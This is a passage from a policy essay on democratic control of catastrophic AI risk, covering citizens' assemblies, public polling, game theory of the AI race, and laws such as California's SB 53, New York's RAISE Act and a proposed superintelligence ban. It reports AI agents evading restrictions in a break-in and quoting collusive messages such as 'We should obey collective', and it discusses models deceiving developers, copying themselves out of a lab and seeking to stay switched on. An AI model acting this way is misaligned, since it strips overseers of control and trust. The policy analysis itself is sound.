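The political scientist Robert Dahl examined this reasoning in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Guardianship is rule by a minority whose superior knowledge and virtue supposedly entitle them to govern, an idea Dahl traced to Plato. He thought American nuclear policy already came close to it, because a few officials and strategists made decisions that could kill millions, and voters had hardly any influence on those decisions.

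Dahl's answer starts from what guardians would need to know, including technical matters such as what a weapon does and how an enemy might respond. They would also need to know which aims are worth pursuing and how much to risk for them, and they would have to act on that knowledge instead of serving themselves. A physicist can calculate how many people a warhead would kill, but that calculation does not settle whether defending an ally is worth a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, and the physicist has no more authority on that question than the people who would die.

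AI executives already make judgements about acceptable risk. Sam Altman, explaining how OpenAI's approach to guardrails differs from Anthropic's, said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may be right about the trade-off, but running an AI company does not make him a better judge of it than a nurse or a bus driver.

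Dahl's answer works less well when people share the same values but disagree about facts. Hardly anyone wants humanity to go extinct. If one person opposes a training run because she puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent, and another supports it because he puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, a vote cannot show which estimate is right.

A democracy can set a limit on risk and let specialists decide what falls within it. Legislatures do something similar when they give a central bank an inflation target and leave interest rates to economists. They keep control because they can change the target or replace the bank's governors. But nobody can measure the probability of extinction the way economists measure inflation, so the limit for AI would have to refer to things inspectors can observe, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Choosing those things takes both technical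 knowledge and a view about how much danger is acceptable.

The argument for secrecy also justifies withholding only specific dangerous information. A government has to hide its launch codes, but it can publish its policy on when it would use nuclear weapons. It could likewise keep the recipe for a virus secret and let the public decide how much risk to accept that a model will reveal such a recipe.

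Dahl did not assume that citizens already knew enough. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand people chosen by lot, who would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their choice. The citizens' assemblies now proposed for AI closely resemble it.

### Whose catastrophe, and whose remedy

Researchers who study human extinction could become guardians too. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working in the field themselves, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

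Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential definition of existential risk depends on contested moral beliefs. Under Nick Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. A nuclear war that kills everyone would meet this definition, and so would a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three beliefs: that there is value in humans becoming something more than human (transhumanism), that the total sum of well-being should be as large as possible (total utilitarianism), and that the far future can outweigh the present (strong longtermism).

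Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide a disproportionate share of their funding. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they object to relying on one when all of humanity would bear the consequences of a mistake.

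A researcher's values also affect which remedies seem acceptable. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance and policing to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. Some people would accept that, while others would fear a dictator taking over the system. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp call this "response risk", the chance that a response to catastrophic risk does more harm than good. They also criticise Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century but recommends research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. They suspect that researchers in the field want what advanced AI could bring, since the same researchers are more willing to halt dangerous experiments in biology.

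That suspicion fits the field less well now that many of its members have called for pauses and bans. But a ban can also create guardians. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes forbidding anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, except for one international laboratory called MAGIC. The laboratory would have closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances, and would build more capable systems once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged them safe and beneficial. Miotti says this would allow democratic oversight. Elected leaders would have some control over the laboratory, but ordinary citizens would find it very hard to learn what it was doing, let alone object.

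Cremer and Kemp's criticism is weaker against the simple fear that AI will kill everyone. They accept that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction, and they want researchers to study its likelihood separately from which futures are good. The consent argument depends only on this narrower concern. People with different values will still disagree about how much to give up to reduce the risk.

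### Why experts disagree

Citizens who want to start from the experts' estimate will find that there isn't one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Katja Grace's much larger surveys also produced a wide range of answers. Field wanted to know what lay behind the differences, and emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, of whom 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of them were:

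| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could simply switch them off, and that others exaggerated the danger. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

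Those in the "tool" cluster also knew less about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AIs with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Learning such arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, and they knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning methods.

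The disagreement is less complete than the two clusters suggest. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. Since these figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Future events may also settle some of the factual questions. Only 27 percent of respondents, surveyed before the rapid progress of 2026, thought existing methods could produce AGI. Citizens could ask each side what it expects to happen within a year and then check whether it did, without understanding how the models work.

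Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks. Voters thought the risks more likely and more damaging than experts did, but the two groups ranked them similarly. Both thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage. This suggests that voters can distinguish a likely harm from a severe one. It does not show that voters are right, because nobody knows the true probabilities, and the experts were the few who replied out of 8,000.

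### What opinion polls measure

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked, "who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose an option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and nongovernmental organisations. Because this option put bodies that answer to governments together with private groups that do not, the survey cannot show which kind of body people wanted in charge. About 26 percent of the voters and 15 percent of the experts chose technology companies, and voters were warier of national governments than experts were. The Transformative Futures Institute, a nonprofit where several of the researchers work, paid for the survey.

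YouGov found even more distrust of companies in 2023, in polls for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and ControlAI, two groups that favour stricter rules. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, reports that 82 percent of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI and 78 percent supported a "global watchdog". YouGov ran these polls when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 on the speed of AI development.

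| Pollster or sponsor | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
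| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart and offered almost the same four choices, yet 55 percent of people wanted companies to stop or slow down in the CBS News poll, compared with 77 percent in Quinnipiac's. Chance cannot explain this 22-point gap, because the polls' margins of error are 2.5 and 3.5 points, which makes the margin for the difference about √(2.5² + 3.5²), or 4.3 points. Much of the gap is probably due to Quinnipiac asking about "powerful" systems and giving people a reason to wait, although the two pollsters also recruit people differently. Someone who chose to slow down in Quinnipiac's poll may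 object to speed only until a model has passed a safety test.

A smaller difference in wording may have affected the other September and October polls. AP-NORC's question mentioned that the pace might be about right, and 27 percent chose that answer, compared with 21 percent in *The Economist*'s poll, whose question did not mention it.

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls with a party breakdown, but in three of them most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. The exception was the CBS News poll, in which 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

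Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63 percent favoured a pause in both AI development and data-centre construction so that the country could put safeguards in place. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a higher electricity bill could both support such a pause, so the result does not show which concern is more common.

None of the five poll questions that Hendrix compares mentioned a drawback of slowing down, such as a delayed cure for a disease or a Chinese lead in AI. The answers show that Americans are uneasy about the pace, but not what they would give up to change it. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls only broadly indicate how people may judge particular proposals.

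### The race as a stag hunt

A citizens' assembly would let people weigh such drawbacks before they answer. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has wanted to use assemblies for AI since at least 2023, when she co-wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In September 2026, she and Audrey Tang also argued that a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, could help rivals trust one another enough to slow down.

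They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller meal but a certain one, and the stag would then escape. For AI developers, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country can gain by racing. Some invented payoffs for one laboratory show how this works:

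| | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory paces itself | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will pace itself. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. The laboratory should pace itself only if

4*p* > 3, or *p* > 3/4

A laboratory that is 70 percent sure its rival will slow down will still race, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. A little more confidence in the rival would be enough to make it slow down, without force or a change in what it wants. This is harder with more rivals. If there are four, and any one of them can undo the benefit by racing, being 90 percent sure of each gives only a 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66 percent, chance that all four will hold back (assuming that they decide independently). The laboratory would need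 to be about 93 percent sure of each before it slowed down.

Olle Häggström described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by betraying a rival who cooperates. Which game the laboratories are playing depends on how dangerous they think a lone lead would be. If such a lead is worth 5 when it goes well and 0 when it ends in disaster, and the chance of disaster is *q*, then racing against a rival that paces itself is worth 5(1 − *q*). When *q* is 40 percent, this is 3, as in the table. When *q* is below 20 percent, it is more than 4, and the laboratory will race even if it is certain that its rival won't.

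An assembly that builds trust can therefore help only players who already take the danger seriously. People who dismiss the risk have no reason to agree with Landemore and Tang that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead "that might ruin everyone". Hendrix reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes this would value a lone lead above every other outcome in the table.

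Landemore and Tang think there are two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies use the Chinese threat as their main argument against binding rules, so ending the race between countries would take that argument away. In both races, rivals need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. People chosen by lot could not inspect a training run themselves, but they could appoint the inspectors and set the limits, and they would have less to gain from a false report than a company or a government would.

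Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. But she would build that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, whereas Landemore and Tang think rivals can escape a stag hunt without coercion. Enforceable brakes would also work on a country that preferred to race alone.

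### What earlier assemblies could decide

An assembly's verdict will reassure a rival only if somebody acts on it. On the scale in *Democratic AI is Possible*, a company that decides alone is at L0, one that only takes advice is at L1, and one that citizens' decisions bind is at L3. The scale has three other levels:

- **L2:** Citizens write a decision that takes effect unless the company uses a veto under rules fixed in advance.
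- **L4:** The company promises in advance that certain events will automatically start a binding process.
- **L5:** Citizens' institutions also control when and how such processes happen.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes the main experiments that AI companies have run, none of which went beyond L1.

| Experiment | Who took part | What the company received |
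|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Opinions on harassment in virtual reality |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Opinions on how chatbots should behave and handle data |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for training a research model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototypes of ways to consult the public |
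| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Answers about how they use AI and what they hope for |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment probably had the most effect on a model. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas than the company's standard one, which suggests that people without technical training can improve a technical product. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. But a small internal team wrote the new "constitution" for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic was free to do this because it had never promised to ask the public again.

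None of these experiments asked people whether a company should train a more powerful model, so they are weak evidence of how well citizens would judge a catastrophic risk.

Landemore points to Ireland and France as evidence that governments know how to run assemblies. The results there depended on what politicians did next. An Irish assembly recommended allowing abortion, and the government put the question to a referendum in 2018, which made the change binding. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate unfiltered, and then rejected some of them. In Canada, assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, but the recommendations alone could not create either.

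A 2023 Carnegie Endowment report on the 2021 Global Assembly on climate concluded that institutions will not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related objection that scholars pay too much attention to random selection and deliberation and too little to enduring democratic publics. Unions and political parties can keep pressing for action after an assembly has disbanded.

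Landemore does not expect a global assembly to have legal force. She compares the AI constitution it might write to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chips. Such pressure might change how governments behave over a generation, but it would give a laboratory little confidence about what its rival will do in the next year.

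*Democratic AI is Possible* warns that moving to a higher level, with more binding power, is risky if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because a company could be stuck with a bad decision.

### Speed and capture

Assemblies take long to organise. In early 2024, Landemore wrote that supporters planned to launch a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly at a UN summit that September. It first met in January 2026, when 105 people chosen by lottery began to discuss the climate and food crises, and its organisers planned to turn to AI later that year (DeSmog's *Can Ordinary Citizens Change How the World Is Governed?* (2026)). If METR's time horizon for AI kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold during a year-long assembly, and members might end up judging a technology very different from the one they had studied.

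Landemore proposes consulting the public in three stages, each at a different speed. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, which could produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, national assemblies and a global one could confirm, change or replace it.

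To combine public decisions with fast action, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance, officials could respond to an emergency within them, and an assembly could later review whether the officials had acted legitimately. For example, citizens might decide that a regulator must halt a training run within a day if a model copies itself outside the laboratory, and must publish its reasons within a month. They would not have to understand how the model escaped. This answers much of the argument for guardians, since experts could act quickly without choosing their own limits. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* even counts slowness as an advantage, because deliberation may delay decisions "just enough" for people to consider safety.

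*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that random selection protects assemblies from capture, because members don't run for office and so have no campaigns for lobbyists to fund. But the organisers choose the question, the witnesses and the reading material, and a company could influence all of these. It would have even more influence over the first stage of Landemore's plan, in which its own model would ask the questions and summarise the answers.

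Landemore acknowledges this problem. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualistic than any society. Having several models debate might expose some of these biases, but the same few companies would still control them all.

An assembly could also reach a wrong conclusion and make that error harder to correct. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, imagines a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s that concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Governments might have cited that conclusion for decades. The post predicts that AI safety will not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. If so, the organisers would have to either put extinction on the agenda themselves or leave it out because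 the members had not raised it.

### Consent across borders

No global body can authorise or forbid a training run on behalf of everyone it might endanger. Governments, companies, academics and civil society took part in the two-day dialogue on AI governance that the United Nations opened in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to add public deliberation to such meetings. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hope a global assembly could weaken the rivalry between countries.

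An assembly meant to reassure both Washington and Beijing would need China to take part, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) shows that the conditions for this are poor. The Chinese government could refuse to allow a lottery or interfere with the selection. Members who feared punishment at home could not freely say that their own country should slow down. Landemore's faster online stage would also have trouble including China, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI do not officially serve the mainland, and Chinese companies would have to run a parallel consultation. An assembly without China might still help American companies trust one another, but they would still have the excuse that China is racing.

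An assembly of 105 people drawn by an equal lottery of the world's population would have about 18 members from China, 19 from India and 4 from the United States. Americans could object that four people are too few to speak for the country where most of the leading companies operate and whose courts would have to enforce a limit. People elsewhere could reply that an American election leaves out about 96 percent of those exposed to the risk. The two methods can give opposite answers. If every American favoured a training run and 55 percent of everyone else opposed it, the run would have unanimous support in the United States but lose a world vote by about 53 percent to 47.

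A country that permits a dangerous training run exposes the whole world to the danger, while forbidding the run puts no one abroad in new danger, although people abroad may have to wait longer for a medicine. A national vote can therefore be enough to refuse the risk on everyone's behalf, even if it is not enough to accept it.

Requiring every country to agree would bring back the problem with individual vetoes, because one government could block a project that nearly everyone else wanted. The European Union avoids this for many laws by requiring the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. A similar rule for AI would stop a few populous countries from deciding for the rest, and many small countries from outvoting most of humanity. It would still depend on the United States and China accepting a result that went against them.

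## How legislatures have used catastrophic risk

No world body can yet decide how much danger from AI is acceptable, so the decision falls to the European Union and to national and state legislatures. Some legislators now talk about AI ending humanity, but the laws passed to prevent catastrophe mostly require documentation, while some smaller and better understood harms are banned outright.

### The Senate hearings of 2023

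On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He asked Congress to create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models.

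In July Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. In September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced models, along with a right to sue AI companies and protections for children and consumers. Catastrophic risk was only part of the Senate's agenda on AI. Its leaders held nine closed forums that autumn, of which one concerned doomsday scenarios and most of the others dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Congress did not enact Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, and the states went on to legislate instead.

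### How large a catastrophe has to be

California enacted a law on catastrophic AI risk at its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). State Assembly staff described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

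The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
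- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law does not mention extinction, and its threshold for a catastrophe is closer to a bad plane crash, so a legislator who considered superintelligence a fantasy could still vote for it. Because the harm must come from a "single incident", the deaths would not add up to a catastrophe under the statute if a model helped a thousand different criminals kill one person each. For the same reason, the law does not cover Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative path to disaster, in which many lesser harms weaken a society until it collapses.

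New York uses almost the same words in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The earlier version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered harm to 100 or more people, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts, and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The final act counts more events as catastrophes because its casualty threshold is lower, but it cut the fines by 90% and dropped the ban on release.

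The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers instead to systemic risk, which comes from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and because it includes fundamental rights, widespread discrimination could qualify. The code of practice that companies can follow to comply is narrower and requires them to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

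| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the European Commission can add others |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Any provider of a covered model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
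| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

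A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, though it cannot stop a company in California from training the model. Neither state law gives anyone the power to restrict or withdraw a model.

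### What companies must disclose, and to whom

Both state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. The laws require developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. But each developer writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept, so it could comply with one that tolerated a 10 percent chance of disaster, provided it described its approach honestly.

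Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Both states exempt these summaries and reports of safety incidents from public records law, and California also exempts whistleblowers' reports. Instead, California will publish anonymous, combined figures each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. California's legislators explained the exemption by saying that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety. That would justify removing dangerous details, such as instructions for making a virus, but the exemption covers the whole report.

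The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI safety incident of the year, shows how little a company may have to report even to the authorities. SB 53, the country's first frontier safety law, was already in force when OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, but the break-in may not have counted as a "critical safety incident" under the statute. The statute lists four kinds. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's attorney general could argue that OpenAI's agents did this when they evaded their restrictions, but the company's lawyers could reply that the agents did so without deceiving anyone.

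California's law protects employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing safety incidents, so other employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The act also bars cities and counties, including San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

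New York's law goes a little further towards licensing. A large developer may not build, release or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can also write rules. But the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the office does not decide whether a model is safe enough to build, release or operate.

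### Newsom's change of course

By September 2026 Newsom had gone beyond disclosure, signing a law under which California will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. On 18 September he ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to put the recent oversight laws into effect faster, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order also revived the idea of an emergency shutdown, which was part of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

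Newsom's reasons appear in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and agents that defeated AI companies' security protocols. He had heard warnings of catastrophe in 2024 and judged them insufficient for SB 1047. He seems to have needed actual incidents to change his position, though he is also a possible presidential candidate, and several of his potential rivals were publishing AI plans that month. An executive order is weak as a permanent safeguard because the next governor can revoke it, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

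### How Sanders came to propose a ban

Bernie Sanders had already introduced two other AI bills in 2026, with different justifications. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed safeguards. The first finding in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers to warnings of "catastrophic consequences". But when the two announced the bill, Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills as well as "existential harm". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the delay would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

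In April Sanders turned to the risk of extinction and hosted a panel of American and Chinese scientists at the Capitol, a move that advocates of the present-harms case criticised. Announcing the panel, he quoted the 2023 letter that had called for a pause. According to the Kashmir Reader, he said there had since been no pause, no treaty and no serious discussion in Congress of "this existential threat". The panel was not a formal hearing and did not consider a bill. Improve the News' *Sanders Hosts US-China AI Safety Panel at Capitol* summarises the main objection, that Sanders would let Beijing shape America's AI policy and give China a competitive advantage. Supporters answered that the companies admit they may lose control, and that no country can deal with that danger alone.

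In June Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a half share in each of the largest AI companies, with voting shares and board seats for the government. This would put the public on the highest rung of the ladder of control, yet he justified it mainly by present harms. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he cites threats to jobs, privacy and mental health, and complains that a few oligarchs are deciding AI's future "with no democratic input". Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) agrees that concentrated power is the most urgent danger from AI but rejects this remedy. One difficulty is that a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it delayed one of OpenAI's models.

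Sanders seems to treat catastrophic risk and present harms as compatible concerns. According to the summary of his *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, AI "kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". He also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5 percent of Americans thought that people who represent their interests were leading AI's development.

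### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their ban on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), relies heavily on the summer's break-ins. It quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another, including "We should obey collective", and cites the use of AI to create new viruses. It also lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind.

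The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first definition changed during September. The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, referred to abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the early wording, that could have made Astra illegal. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It still leaves open which humans to compare them with. A system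 might outperform an average adult at most tasks years before it outperformed the best specialist in each.

The second definition avoids that problem, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

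The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the pause would cover new models that took no more computation to train than one released more than three years ago. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before release.

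Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere, supported by export controls. Congress can make this official policy, but the president conducts negotiations, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

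Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, a Democrat and a Republican proposed a much weaker one, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely.

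Sanders and Casar's bill will almost certainly lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The objection that the ban covers AI already in use

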